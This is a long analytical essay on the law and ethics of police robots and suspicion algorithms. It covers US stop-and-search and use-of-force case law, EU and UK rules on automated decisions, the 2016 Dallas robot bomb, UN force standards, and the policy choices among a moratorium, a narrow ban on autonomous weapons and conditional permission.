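Unlike a fine sent by post, a stop takes away someone's freedom to leave. The leading US case on stops is *Terry v. Ohio* (1968). A Cleveland detective had watched two men take turns walking past a shop window and looking in, about a dozen times in all. He suspected they were planning a robbery, so he approached them, asked their names and patted down the outer clothing of one of them, John Terry, where he found a pistol. The Supreme Court upheld what he did, although he lacked probable cause, the stronger evidence that an arrest requires.

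This case established the standard of reasonable suspicion. An officer must have more than a hunch and be able to point to specific facts that, together with rational inferences from them, suggest criminal activity. To frisk someone, or pat them down for weapons, the officer must also reasonably believe that the person is armed and dangerous.

Each act can be innocent on its own, since anyone may look into a shop window. McFadden became suspicious because of the repetition and what he inferred about its purpose. Cameras and software could count the dozen passes more reliably than he did, but it is harder to decide whether software may also infer that purpose.

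Human officers don't set a high standard for stopping people. *Lockstepping Through Stop-And-Frisk* quotes the US Justice Department's finding that police in Ferguson, Missouri, had a "pattern of suspicionless, legally unsupportable stops". It also reports that Philadelphia police made 250,000 stops in 2009 and later agreed, in a settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, to appoint an independent monitor. If software made fewer unjustified stops than these forces, that would be a serious argument for using it.

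### Can an algorithm's alert supply the suspicion?

Law professor Michael Rich examined this question in *Machine Learning, Automated Suspicion Algorithms, and the Fourth Amendment* (2016). The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures. Rich uses "automated suspicion algorithm" to mean software that applies machine learning to government data to pick out people likely to be involved in crime. Police have long used machines to establish facts, such as a car's speed, but these algorithms also decide whether the facts amount to suspicion, which only humans had done before.

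Rich argues that an alert can contribute to suspicion but can't be sufficient alone, because the legal test depends on all the circumstances and an algorithm uses only the data it receives. Software might flag a man who has walked around a car park for 20 minutes and tried several doors. An officer who arrives might see him holding up a key fob and listening for a beep, which suggests that he is looking for his own car. Somebody has to be able to take that into account before the stop.

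*Kansas v. Glover* (2020) shows that a human may have to add little to a database record to justify a traffic stop. A sheriff's deputy typed a pickup truck's number plate into his computer and learned that its owner, Charles Glover, had a revoked driving licence. The deputy stopped the truck without checking who was driving. The Supreme Court upheld the stop because it is common sense to infer that an owner is probably driving his own car. The American Constitution Society's *The Originalist Road Not Taken in Kansas v. Glover* argues that the case was about police reliance on electronic databases as well as how much suspicion the law requires.

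A patrol robot with a plate reader could do everything the deputy did. But the Court said the inference fails if the officer has information that contradicts it, for example if the owner is in his mid-sixties and the officer sees that the driver is a woman in her mid-twenties. A robot that reads only the plate would not collect this information. If police want to rely on *Glover*, they should have an officer look at the driver before the stop, even though the deputy in the case did not.

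The best counterargument to Rich is that courts already accept alerts from police dogs, whose reasoning nobody can explain. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a trained drug dog's alert can provide probable cause, a higher standard than reasonable suspicion, if the dog has performed well in testing. An algorithm with a better record might seem to deserve the same trust. The comparison works better for software that recognises a particular object or act than for software that gives a person a risk score, because a drug dog responds to a smell that is present at the time. Rich's algorithms look for correlations between innocent conduct and crime, and a correlation across thousands of people may leave out why a particular man is in a car park at night.

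Courts might not insist on any of this. Joh expects them to accept human judgements informed by software, because reasonable suspicion is a flexible standard. Courts often defer to the police because of their expertise, and she argues that this reasoning weakens when the software makes the judgement. Ferguson (2012), in *Predictive Policing and Reasonable Suspicion*, also concluded that crime predictions would significantly affect how courts assess suspicion. *Reasonably Suspicious Algorithms*, which concerns the US border, warns that algorithms could dilute the standard, but recommends statutory limits rather than a ban.

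In *The Automated Fourth Amendment*, Sinha (2024) studied state and federal court opinions and found that courts have failed to insist that the technology's reliability be scrutinized. She proposes that they do so when deciding whether a stop or search was reasonable. That would help defendants, but many people whom police stop are never prosecuted, so no judge examines the alert that led to the stop. Sinha recommends separate policy measures for these people. A department can start by requiring officers to record the facts behind each stop and not accepting "the system flagged him" as one of them.

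### A robot that stops people

Even if a human supplies the suspicion, a robot might carry out the stop. Police Magazine described GoBetween, a prototype from the research institute SRI International that carries out much of a traffic stop. The officer parks behind the motorist and stays in the car while the robot rolls up to the driver's window with a screen, a camera, a signature pad and a ticket printer. The officer still decides on the stop and talks to the motorist, but the robot uses a spike strip in front of the car's rear wheels to detain the motorist.

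Such a robot could make stops safer. Joh's earlier article *Policing Police Robots* (2016) suggests that robots assisting with detentions might reduce the risk of injury to both suspects and officers. Lawmakers then have to decide which of an officer's legal powers and duties should apply to robots. One of Reid's eight issues is identical treatment of robots and officers under the Fourth Amendment. This approach, known as regulatory parity, would let a suspect challenge evidence from a robot as he would evidence from an officer.

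Isaacs and colleagues think parity is right for some rules and wrong for others. They distinguish rules that constrain police, such as the need for suspicion before a stop, from rules that empower them, such as permission to frisk. Constraints exist because certain acts harm people, and an arbitrary detention is no less harmful when a robot carries it out. Powers often exist because an officer is in danger and has to act quickly, which may not be true of a robot. Lawmakers should therefore ask three questions about each rule:

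1. Do we want robots to perform this function at all?
2. Is there a reason to give a robot the same latitude as a human officer?
3. Are the harms that the existing rule is meant to prevent also present when a robot does the job?

Isaacs and colleagues are sceptical that robots should make stops at all. People accept police authority partly because they trust the officer, and a robot's appearance, degree of automation and way of communicating could undermine that trust. Isaacs and colleagues consider banning robot stops or allowing them only under an officer's supervision. Allowing supervised stops seems the better choice for something like GoBetween, where the motorist can talk to a person, but it would be harder to defend for a robot that picks out and detains pedestrians while an officer watches several screens.

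A robot should clearly have less latitude than a human officer to frisk people. Simmons (2020), in *Terry in the Age of Automated Police Officers*, argues that police may frisk a suspect in order to protect the officer, and that this reason doesn't apply when the officer operates a robot from a distance. A suspect with a hidden knife could damage the robot but not injure the officer. The Policing Project accordingly recommends that regulation prohibit robots from touching people to look for weapons or contraband, except to prevent an imminent risk of death or injury.

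The exception is necessary because *Terry* also mentions the safety of others. If a robot has stopped a man outside a crowded school and he reaches for what looks like a gun, the children are in danger wherever the officer is. When officers arrive to take over the stop, they are again within reach of a weapon, so the ordinary rule on frisking applies to them.

A stop by a robot does the same harm as a stop by an officer, so the same limits should apply. The robot would need reasonable suspicion, and the stop could last no longer than its purpose requires. That time limit might be difficult to meet if one officer supervises dozens of robots, as Simmons and other scholars expect. If 30 robots each made one stop an hour, and each stop needed ten minutes of the officer's attention, the officer would have five hours of work every hour. People would wait in the street for someone to decide whether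 to release them. A department that allows robot stops should therefore limit how many can happen at once, and release a person automatically if no officer is available within a few minutes.

### Searches

Police usually need a warrant to search a home, and a judge issues one only if there is probable cause. Police could cite an alert in the application, but the judge still has to decide whether it is good enough, so a human outside the police already makes the main decision, and the robot carries out the search. The Policing Project would require a warrant for a robot whenever an officer would need one to enter the same property or conduct the same surveillance. Its rule follows a 2023 Massachusetts bill and includes the usual exceptions, such as emergencies.

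Parity does not go far enough for drones. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed police to look into a backyard from an aeroplane without a warrant. A drone can fly lower and more quietly, and it costs much less, so aerial surveillance that used to be rare could become routine. Isaacs told *Governing* that the old decisions rest on assumptions that don't fit drones well. The Policing Project would require a warrant for drone surveillance of private property, except in an emergency.

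Powers that protect officers may also need to be narrower when a robot searches a home. After an arrest, police may make a quick "protective sweep" of the house for people who could attack them. Isaacs and colleagues suggest allowing a robot sweep only if officers have reason to believe that someone else is there, since the sweep also protects other people in the house. The Policing Project would allow police to use a robot only for specific, recorded reasons, such as a hazard in the building, even when they have a warrant, because the robot's arrival can frighten the people inside.

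Future robots may also be able to search people without touching them. Simmons has suggested that they could carry millimetre-wave scanners that show what people have in their pockets. The Policing Project's ban on robot frisks would not cover this, because it applies only to physical contact. The warrant rule might cover it, but only where an officer with the same scanner would need a warrant. Lawmakers should close this gap before police buy such scanners, since a robot on patrol could scan everyone who walked past without grounds to suspect any of them.

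### European and British law on decisions made solely by machine

The United States has no general federal law on police decisions that a machine makes alone, but the European Union restricts them in Article 11 of its Law Enforcement Directive, adopted in 2016. The article covers decisions based solely on automated processing of personal data that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. Member states must prohibit such decisions unless EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. Decisions based on sensitive data, such as ethnicity, health or biometric identification, need further protection. Article 11 also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination based on such data.

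The directive is still in force. Member states had until May 2018 to write it into their own law, so what a police robot may do in France or Germany depends on the national statute. An automatic speeding fine would need legal authorisation and a way for the person fined to reach a human. A robot that chose to detain someone would almost certainly come under the same rule. Article 11 doesn't apply when software chooses a patrol route without using personal data. If an officer approves an alert with one click, it is open to dispute whether the decision was "solely" automated. The EU AI Act separately restricts live face recognition by police in public places.

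The United Kingdom had a similar prohibition until its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed it. Police may now let a machine alone make significant decisions about people without a specific law authorising this, unless the decision relies on sensitive data. Decisions that do so need the person's explicit consent or a legal basis for the automated decision. This stricter rule would apply to a decision based on a face match, but usually not to a fine based on a number plate.

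The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", which makes the one-click approval harder to defend. Police must tell the person about such a decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. They can withhold these safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid obstructing an investigation, but a human must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. The Act became law in June 2025, and these provisions took effect in February 2026.

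Reconsideration works better for a fine than for a stop, which may be over before anyone reviews it. The Act also regulates only the use of data and gives a robot no police powers. In England and Wales, the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 gives the main stop-and-search power to a constable who has reasonable grounds for suspicion. A robot is not a constable, so Parliament would have to change that law before a robot could use this power by itself.

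## Use of force

Arguments about "killer robots" in policing often fail to distinguish three arrangements. In the first, remote control, an officer chooses the person, decides that force is justified and gives the command, and the robot only carries it out. In the second, software identifies a threat and recommends a response, but a human has to approve it. In the third, a human switches the system on, and the software then selects a person and harms them without further approval. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) defines autonomous weapons roughly in this third sense, as systems that select and engage targets by processing sensor data.

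So far, police robots have used force by remote control. Joh's *Policing Police Robots* describes the AnBot, a Chinese robot that can patrol by itself but grabs people or uses its electric riot-control tool only when a remote operator commands it.

Software can take over part of the decision to use force almost unnoticed. In *The Use of Killer Robots By Police*, an analysis for the American Civil Liberties Union, Stanley (2016) expected robots to become able to aim weapons without fine human control. If an officer chooses whom to shoot and when, and software only steadies the aim, the officer has still decided to use force. But if the officer gives permission and the software then waits for a clear shot, the person may drop his gun before the software fires. Two useful questions are who last judged that force was necessary, and how much time passed between that judgment and the force reaching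 the person.

A human's approval can also add very little to a robot's decision to use force. Joh points out that an officer will struggle to assess such a decision if nobody can explain how the robot's software reached it. For example, a drone's software might label an object "handgun" when the officers can't see the object themselves.

### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson opened fire on police officers at a protest march in Dallas. He killed five of them, wounded several more and held out in a college building. After negotiations broke down, police chief David Brown decided on an improvised plan. Officers attached about a pound of the plastic explosive C4 to a Remotec F-5, a remote-controlled bomb-disposal robot, moved it close to Johnson and detonated the charge, killing him. According to Joh, American police had never before deliberately used a robot to deliver deadly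 force. The Policing Project reports no lethal use of a robot by US police since.

Humans chose the target, the weapon and the moment, so the Dallas case provides no evidence about how well a machine would judge. The robot let officers deliver the explosive without exposing themselves to Johnson's gun. The case therefore raises the narrower question of whether police may kill someone from a position of safety.

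In January 2018 a Dallas County grand jury declined to charge the officers involved. Grand juries do not explain their decisions, so other police departments learned nothing from this one about when they could do the same.

Commentators mostly applied the ordinary law on deadly force. A commentary published four days later by the Future of Life Institute (2016) concluded that Dallas police had met the standard, since they could reasonably believe that killing Johnson was necessary to prevent death or serious injury. Stanley was more cautious because the precise details were still unknown, but he accepted that police might lawfully kill by remote control in extraordinary situations. He thought it generally makes no legal difference whether an officer uses a robot, a gun or a fist. The choice of weapon matters if it causes shocking suffering or is likely to hit bystanders, and an explosive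 in an occupied building could easily hit bystanders.

Imminence is the hardest part of the legal test to apply. In comments reproduced in *Dallas Police's 'Bomb Robot' Raises Sticky Questions*, a page from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Joh says that the law on police force assumes humans deciding about immediate threats, and asks what that means when the police are far from the suspect. Johnson had just killed five people and was still armed, so he was a deadly threat to anyone who came near, but the robot meant that nobody had to approach. It could also have carried something other than a bomb. A post on the political-science blog Duck of Minerva argues that a robot that can deliver a lethal attack can usually deliver tear gas or a flashbang instead. It is now impossible to know whether gas would have ended this siege. Police who use a robot to kill should at least have to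 explain why they did not use it to deliver something less lethal.

### The UN standards

The UN's standards on police force ask for more than reasonableness. Human Rights Watch draws three cumulative requirements from the Code of Conduct for Law Enforcement Officials, which the General Assembly adopted in 1979, and the Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms of 1990:

- **Necessity:** officers may use force only when strictly necessary. They may use firearms only against grave dangers, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury.
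- **Proportionality:** the force must match the seriousness of the offence and the legitimate aim, and officers must minimise harm.
- **Last resort:** officers should try non-violent means first, as far as possible. They may intentionally kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

Neither document is a treaty. Human Rights Watch uses them to interpret the right to life in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that binds the states that have joined it.

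The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that interprets the Covenant, has addressed autonomous weapons in two general comments. General Comment 36 says that states should not develop or use them, in war or peace, unless their use conforms with the right to life. General Comment 37, from 2020, says that police at an assembly must never use fully autonomous weapons that can apply lethal force without meaningful human intervention. Only General Comment 36 would apply to a siege like the one in Dallas.

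Some UN experts doubt that even remote-controlled weapons can meet these standards. In 2014 Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told a General Assembly committee that an armed drone "can hardly do what police officers are supposed to do", which is to use the minimum force required (Common Dreams, 2014). His objection fits a drone that can only fire a weapon, but it is weaker against one that can also talk to a suspect or wait.

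### Can a machine judge necessity and proportion?

The philosopher Peter Asaro gives the name "deadly design problem" to the question of how to design a robot's dealings with people when violence is one of its options. Asaro (2016), in *Hands up, Don’t Shoot!*, accepts that a robot might learn to recognise raised hands. He thinks that the rest of the legal guidance on force is much harder to build in, and asks researchers to stop designing robots that use violent and lethal force. Human Rights Watch develops a similar argument from the UN standards. Its steps are roughly these:

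1. Police force is lawful only if it is necessary and proportionate, and lethal force only as a last resort.
2. Whether force meets these conditions depends on context, including the person's intentions and state of mind.
3. A machine cannot judge that context well enough.
4. Police should therefore not let a machine choose force.

Step 1 restates the UN standards. Step 2 is true of most encounters. At a protest, someone may wear a gas mask or carry a mock weapon to make a point. Context can matter even when a man is shooting into a crowd, because a second person with a gun may be shooting back at him in self-defence, and software that detects gunfire would have to tell the two apart.

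Step 3 is an empirical claim, but Human Rights Watch supports it mainly with predictions about what machines probably can't do, rather than with test results. The claim is easier to assess in parts.

Recognising a weapon is easier than judging whether the person holding it means to use it. Companies already sell software that they say can find weapons in a video feed, but even if it works, a person may hold a gun without meaning to use it.

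Reading people's intentions is harder, partly because they may behave differently in front of a machine. Human Rights Watch suggests that a frightened person might move in ways that the software misclassifies as a threat. Such differences would also make it less reliable to test the software on recordings of past police encounters, because the people in those recordings were facing human officers.

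Human Rights Watch saw little prospect of a machine that could defuse a standoff as a human could. Of its predictions, this one has held up worst. AI systems now hold long, fluent conversations on emotional subjects, and police could connect one to a robot's loudspeaker. It is no longer reasonable to treat talking as something only humans can do, though such a system might still be unable to persuade an armed man to surrender.

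The last part of deciding whether to use force is weighing the threat against the harm. Language models can already give sensible answers about how much force a written scenario justifies. But a robot would have to write the scenario itself, from a partial view of a moving scene. If it recorded that a man had ignored two warnings when he had not heard them, good reasoning afterwards would not correct the mistake.

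So the evidence doesn't support the strong version of step 3, that no machine will ever be able to make these judgements. The argument requires only the weaker claim that police shouldn't hand the decision to a machine until someone has shown that it can make the whole decision under realistic conditions. This would be very difficult to show, because nobody can ethically expose volunteers to a machine that might shoot them, and real sieges are rare and differ widely.

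A fair test would also compare the machine with officers, who make mistakes too. *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (Heyns, 2017) proposes a version of the Turing test in which experts try to tell from the outcomes of decisions whether a human or a machine made them. Heyns was writing about soldiers and expected machines to do well in a growing number of cases, although he would hold them to a higher standard than the average soldier. If a machine passed, this argument against it would fail.

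### The argument from dignity

Heyns therefore separates the question "can they do it?" from "should they do it?" and answers no to the second even for a machine that outperforms humans. His argument has four steps:

1. Every person has a value of their own, so a decision to kill must include deliberation about whether it is really necessary to kill this person.
2. Only someone who understands what a life is worth can deliberate in this way.
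3. Machines don't have this understanding, and their programmers decided in advance, without knowing the person or the situation.
4. A machine that chooses to kill therefore violates human dignity, even if the law would have allowed a human to kill the same person.

Heyns compares step 3 to the mandatory death penalty. Many lawyers think a legislature violates the right to life when it orders death for everyone who meets certain criteria, because a judge has to consider each case. In this comparison, programmers who write rules for killing are in the legislature's position. Human Rights Watch likewise argues that developers reduce people to data points long before anyone is in danger. Asaro's earlier article, *Human rights, automation, and the dehumanization of lethal decision-making*, proposes a related legal duty not to delegate the power to start lethal force to a machine. This duty would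 apply in peacetime as well as war.

Better technology affects this argument less than the previous one. Present AI systems can write movingly about grief or give reasons to spare someone, but this doesn't establish that they understand death as a person does. Heyns goes further and says that machines by their nature never can, though he doesn't need this claim to object to the machines police could buy now.

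Step 1 is easier to attack, since officers who shoot in a fraction of a second hardly deliberate either. Heyns replies that deliberation has to happen somewhere in the decision, but not necessarily before every shot. But this reply allows more automation than it might seem to. Suppose a police chief studied a siege like the one in Dallas, decided the gunman had to die, and sent in a robot to find him by face recognition and kill him. Heyns says this may not count as full autonomy, because a human picked the target, though it also depends on how much time passes before the attack. Human Rights Watch would ban the robot anyway, because it wants to prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people.

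The most serious objection to requiring officers to make the decision is that a machine might wrongly kill fewer people. Suppose officers wrongly killed ten people in a thousand standoffs and a machine wrongly killed two. Relying on officers would then lead to eight more wrongful deaths, and those eight people had dignity too. Heyns answers that the right to life protects a dignified life rather than bare survival, so counting lives can't settle the question. However, his answer doesn't rule out a human who decides with the machine's help. If this arrangement also reduced wrongful killings to two, nobody would have to choose between dignity and saving lives. That choice would arise only if involving a human led to more wrongful killings than leaving the decision to the machine.

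Heyns also values the possibility of mercy. A human may hold back even when the law permits killing, as the German fighter pilot Franz Stigler did in 1943 when he escorted a crippled Allied bomber to safety instead of shooting it down. Human discretion also allows cruelty, however. Designers could give a machine some restraint by setting its threshold for force well above the legal minimum, but the machine would still treat everyone who crossed that threshold alike, whereas Stigler was responding to one particular crew.

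The argument is strongest against killing and weaker against lesser force, because holding someone's arm is not a decision about whether he lives. But lethal and lesser force are hard to separate reliably in practice. Joh reports that at least 48 people died in 2015 in incidents in which police used Tasers, so a robot authorized to use one would sometimes kill.

The dignity argument will matter little to someone who judges a policy only by the number of lives it saves. That person still has sufficient reason to oppose machine-chosen force today, because there is no convincing test of it. The dignity argument becomes more important if such a test ever succeeds.

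### A robot has no life to defend

The case for letting robots use force begins with the danger that officers face. In *Defensive Killing by Police*, Page (2023) examines encounters in which someone might be reaching for a gun. An officer who waits to see what is in the person's hand is more likely to die, so officers sometimes shoot people who turn out to have been holding a phone or nothing.

A robot can wait to see whether a suspect is holding a gun, because the police risk only a machine if he is. Heyns, who opposes autonomous weapons, nevertheless describes how a ground robot could move closer to an unidentified person and fire only if that person fires first, where a frightened soldier might shoot at once. A robot also doesn't get angry or tired. Isaacs and colleagues add that robots may let police use weaker weapons. A Taser's range is often too short for an officer to use it against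 an armed man, but an operator could bring a robot close enough. Sometimes the police need no weapon at all, as in 2016, when the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department used a robot to disarm a barricaded suspect.

These advantages are substantial and could save people whom the police now kill by mistake, but most of the advantages don't require a machine to choose the force. An operator in a van down the street is in no danger either, and can also wait and pick a weaker weapon. He can still become angry or tired, but a department can relieve a tired operator. Letting the machine choose mainly adds speed and the ability to act when the radio link fails or when one officer supervises too many robots.

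US courts judge whether an officer's use of force was objectively reasonable, and under *Graham v. Connor* (1989) they allow for decisions made under pressure. Joh explains that courts defer to the police because human judgement is fallible under stress and because officers fear for their lives. Neither reason applies to a robot, so she asks whether robots should be allowed to use force in fewer circumstances than humans.

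A police robot should not use force against a person when only the robot is in danger. A man who shoots at a patrol robot in an empty car park is destroying property, and police may not kill people to protect property. Joh considers whether a robot might use proportionate non-lethal force to save itself, with a human's authorisation. Isaacs and colleagues say that shooting at a police robot hardly justifies force against the shooter. Their view is better, given how often supposedly non-lethal weapons kill. Joh notes that the law may eventually treat robots as more than property, but there would have to be a very good reason to give a robot the same status as an officer.

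The remaining reason to use force is to defend other people, which is also why the Policing Project's ban on robot frisks has an exception. If the man in the car park is holding a hostage and reaches into his jacket, waiting to see what he takes out might get the hostage killed. The decision then depends again on reading his intentions correctly.

Distance may also make force more common, partly because an operator has a poorer sense of the scene than someone standing in it. Isaacs and colleagues warn that operators may come to see a suspect as a figure on a screen, and that several people watching the same feed may each feel less responsible. They also acknowledge that a calm group in a control room might decide better than one frightened officer. The evidence for dehumanisation comes largely from military drones, so the size of the effect in policing is uncertain. Stanley expects overuse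 to be worse with Tasers and tear gas than with lethal weapons, because police see the stakes as lower. Total harm could therefore rise even if each use of a weaker weapon did less harm. Robots that turned 20 shootings a year into 20 Taser shocks would clearly help, but the benefit would be much less clear if they also led to another 500 shocks of people whom officers would have talked down.

### Moratorium, narrow ban or permission under conditions

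Three policies are on offer, and they would have treated Dallas differently.

| Policy | Force by remote control | Force chosen by a machine | The Dallas bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium on all robotic force | Prohibited for now | Prohibited for now | Prohibited |
| Ban on autonomous weapons only | Left to the ordinary law on force | Prohibited | Allowed if the ordinary law allows it |
| Permission under conditions | Allowed if the conditions are met | Prohibited | Probably prohibited, because it replaced one lethal weapon with another |

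The Policing Project's proposed moratorium would prohibit police from arming a robot, using any robot or accessory in a way reasonably likely to kill or injure someone, or using one to threaten a person physically. The second prohibition is important because the robot in Dallas was never designed as a weapon. The Policing Project argues that robotic force is too risky at present because police often escape effective oversight and legal liability, and that researchers know too little about its effects. During the moratorium, a task force that includes community advocates could study the matter and propose standards on force and changes to police immunity. A separate provision would prohibit intentional contact without consent, except in a rescue or to keep people away from a hazard.

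A ban on only autonomous weapons would leave bombs and remote-controlled Tasers under the existing rules. It has the widest support, since people who disagree about Dallas can still agree on it. Joh would keep such a ban until there are policies on control, security and accountability. Stanley called autonomous force "an entirely separate issue" and said the country was far from ready for it. But the ban would not address overuse by human operators, which was Stanley's main concern.

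Isaacs and colleagues see a strong case for never arming police robots. They nevertheless set out conditions, because they expect some places to permit it:

- Operators must follow strong de-escalation requirements, since they are not in danger themselves.
- Lawmakers might allow robotic force only where it replaces lethal force with something less lethal.
- The weapon stays locked until a supervisor approves its use and certifies that it complies with the guidelines.
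- An independent body reviews every use in public.

The substitution rule is the most valuable of the four, because it limits the robot to situations in which officers could already have used a gun. But an operator can easily evade it afterwards by claiming that he would otherwise have had to shoot. To prevent this, the supervisor should record why lethal force would be lawful at that moment before unlocking the weapon. A lock works well in a siege that lasts for hours, but the delay could be fatal if a hostage has seconds to live. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, proposes the simpler condition that deadly force be limited to imminent risks to life, whatever the technology. This is sound, but it doesn't address Tasers or the operator's safety.

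The main argument against a moratorium is that an armed robot could save many lives in a rare emergency. Isaacs and colleagues worry that one such case could produce a rush to deregulate. The Policing Project worries that one disaster with unregulated weapons could turn the public against rescue robots too. Both are guesses about public reaction. The moratorium is the safer choice for a department whose officers rarely face consequences for unjustified force, because the conditional approach depends on supervisors and reviewers doing their jobs. A department with a strong record of independent review has a better case for the conditional approach, limited to sieges.

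In some places, public opposition has already stopped police from adopting robots equipped to use force. San Francisco approved a proposal for such robots in 2022 and then revoked it after a backlash, and police in Oakland also dropped a similar plan. Boston Dynamics and five other manufacturers pledged not to arm their robots, but Ghost Robotics demonstrated a robot with a firearm, and Axon announced a Taser drone before pausing its development.

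### Treaty talks and legislation

International talks on autonomous weapons have rarely covered police use. Since 2014 states have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, which governs weapons in armed conflict. The expert group under that convention is due to report to a review conference in November 2026. A protocol with the convention's usual scope would not stop police from using, in an ordinary siege, a weapon that their country's army could not use in war.

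The UN General Assembly has no such limit, and it held informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York in May 2025. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that covers law enforcement in peacetime and requires meaningful human control over any use of force. It counted at least 129 countries that support negotiating a binding instrument, but their support doesn't commit them to one that covers the police.

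The European Union's AI Act exempts military systems but applies to the police. Its first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, and none mentions armed robots or force chosen by a machine. In the United States, federal aviation law prohibits armed drones without special authorisation, and Isaacs and colleagues counted seven states with their own laws on arming police drones by 2023. Almost no rules covered ground robots. Bills that year would have prohibited robotic force in New York and required local democratic approval for armed police robots in California. Without such laws, the Policing Project observes, little prevents a department from arming a ground robot.

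## Split-second decisions

A police officer sometimes has less than a second to decide whether to shoot. US courts make allowance for this when they judge the officer. People often give the same time pressure as a reason to let a robot use force without a human operator, because a person watching a video feed may react too late to help anyone.

### What courts allow for haste

The allowance comes from *Graham v. Connor* (1989). Dethorne Graham, a diabetic, felt an insulin reaction coming on and asked a friend to drive him to a shop for orange juice. He hurried in, saw the queue and hurried out again. A police officer from Charlotte, North Carolina, who saw this became suspicious and stopped the friend's car. By Graham's account, which the Supreme Court accepted for the purposes of the appeal, other officers handcuffed him, ignored his friend's pleas for sugar and threw him headfirst into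 a police car. According to the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), he had a broken foot and an injured shoulder afterwards. The police then learned that nothing had happened in the shop and drove him home.

The Court held that judges should ask whether the force was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. The officer's motives don't matter. FLETC's *Part II*, a training page from the US government's police academies, quotes the Court's statement that courts must allow for "split-second judgments" in "tense, uncertain and rapidly evolving" circumstances. FLETC adds that an officer need not have chosen the best option, only a reasonable one.

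The officers in Graham's own case hardly had to make split-second decisions. They had time to look in his wallet for the diabetic decal he told them about and to let him drink the juice a friend brought. The Court didn't decide whether they had acted reasonably, and sent the case back.

Four of the twelve regional federal appeals courts later narrowed the question to the moment when the officer came under threat. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that practice in *Barnes v. Felix* (2025). Officer Roberto Felix had stopped Ashtian Barnes outside Houston in 2016 for suspected toll violations. When Barnes's car began to move, Felix jumped onto the doorsill and fired two shots inside, killing Barnes. Felix couldn't see into the car because his head was above the roof. He fired the first shot about two seconds after he jumped. The lower courts considered only those two seconds and ruled for Felix because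 an officer clinging to a moving car could reasonably fear for his life.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the two-second window. It accepted that the moment of the shooting will often matter most, but held that the inquiry "has no time limit" and that earlier events can help either side. In its main example, *Plumhoff v. Rickard* (2014), they helped the police. Officers shot a driver whose car had almost stopped, and the preceding five-minute chase, at speeds sometimes above 100 miles per hour, helped to justify the shots. The court left open whether an officer's own part in creating the danger should count against him, and it returned Felix's case to the lower courts without deciding whether the shooting was lawful.

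When a police robot is at the scene, a court that looks beyond the moment when force was used can consider what the dispatcher said, why the police sent the robot, where the operator parked it and why an officer was standing next to it. The operator may also have had far more time to decide than an officer in a doorway. In a comment on the Dallas bomb, Wanebo (2019) argues that courts should defer less to an officer who has time to consider her options and could use less lethal force, but concludes that the Dallas police acted reasonably even under this stricter standard.

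### The argument from speed

The argument for autonomy from speed has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some threats unfold faster than a remote human can respond.
2. A machine can respond in time.
3. The delay costs lives.
4. So the machine should act alone.

*Policing Police Robots* says that some battlefield decisions take fractions of a second, so waiting for a human to approve or veto a counterattack may waste critical time. It adds that one operator may be unable to follow the decisions of dozens of robots.

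There is good evidence for the first premise, even for humans in the room. In *Reasonableness and Reaction Time*, Blair, Pollock and colleagues (2011) tested 24 participants, most of them SWAT officers, against 30 volunteers playing armed suspects. The officer stood ten feet away with a training gun already aimed and ordered the suspect to drop a gun that pointed at the floor or at the suspect's own head. Four in five suspects had instructions to shoot, and the rest surrendered. Suspects fired an average of 0.38 seconds after their gun hand first moved, and officers fired an average of 0.39 seconds after that movement. In the 159 usable exchanges, the officer fired first in 39%, the suspect in 49%, and the rest were ties.

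These conditions favoured the officers, who worked in well-lit rooms and knew they would meet someone with a gun. An operator who sees the same movement through a camera and has to send a command back would be slower.

Part of an operator's delay, though, depends on how many robots the department chooses to assign him. If he watches 20 robots in turn for three seconds each, he looks at any one of them once a minute. His workload is then the main reason he is too slow to supervise a robot.

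The second premise requires a machine to both recognise the threat and act quickly. Blair and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which officers from Tempe, Arizona, fired on average 0.31 seconds after a light came on. They spent 0.23 seconds processing what they saw and 0.08 moving the trigger finger, so software could in principle save most of the time. When officers had to interpret several rows of lights, their average rose to 0.56 seconds, 9% shot when they should not have, and 4% failed to shoot when they should have.

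A machine also has to wait for information. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes about 11 frames in 0.38 seconds, and a hand or a pocket may still hide the object in the first few. The software can decide from those early frames and risk shooting a man holding a phone, or wait for a clearer view and lose some of its speed advantage.

As for the third premise, delay can lead to a death only if somebody is in danger. Delay can also save a life, because a man whose phone might be mistaken for a gun survives if nobody shoots until they can see what he is holding.

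### A man raises an object

Suppose an armed ground robot faces a man who suddenly raises something from his side. The human reaction times in the timeline below come from the experiments above. The other times are illustrative assumptions, which a department would have to replace with measurements of its own robot and radio link.

| Stage | Operator decides (seconds) | Machine decides (seconds) | Basis |
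|---|---|---|---|
| Camera captures the movement | 0.03 | 0.03 | Assumed: one frame at 30 a second |
| Video reaches the operator | 0.10–0.50 | None | Assumed |
| Recognition and decision | 0.31–0.56, including a finger movement | 0.05–0.20 | Blair and colleagues for humans; assumed for software |
| Command reaches the robot | 0.05–0.25 | None | Assumed |
| Robot acts | 0.10–0.50 | 0.10–0.50 | Assumed |
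| **Total** | **0.59–1.84** | **0.18–0.73** | |

If the object is a gun and the man fires after 0.38 seconds, the operator is too late even with the fastest link. This holds whatever the assumed figures, because officers with no link at all only matched the suspects' speed. The robot fires 0.2 seconds before the man if its software and weapon are both quick, but 0.35 seconds after him if both are slow. The second premise is therefore true of only some robots.

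When only the robot is at risk, no split-second decision is needed, because no one's life is in danger. The operator can take ten seconds to find out whether what a person is holding is a gun. A robot that fired by itself after 0.18 seconds would save no lives and might kill someone who only wanted to film it.

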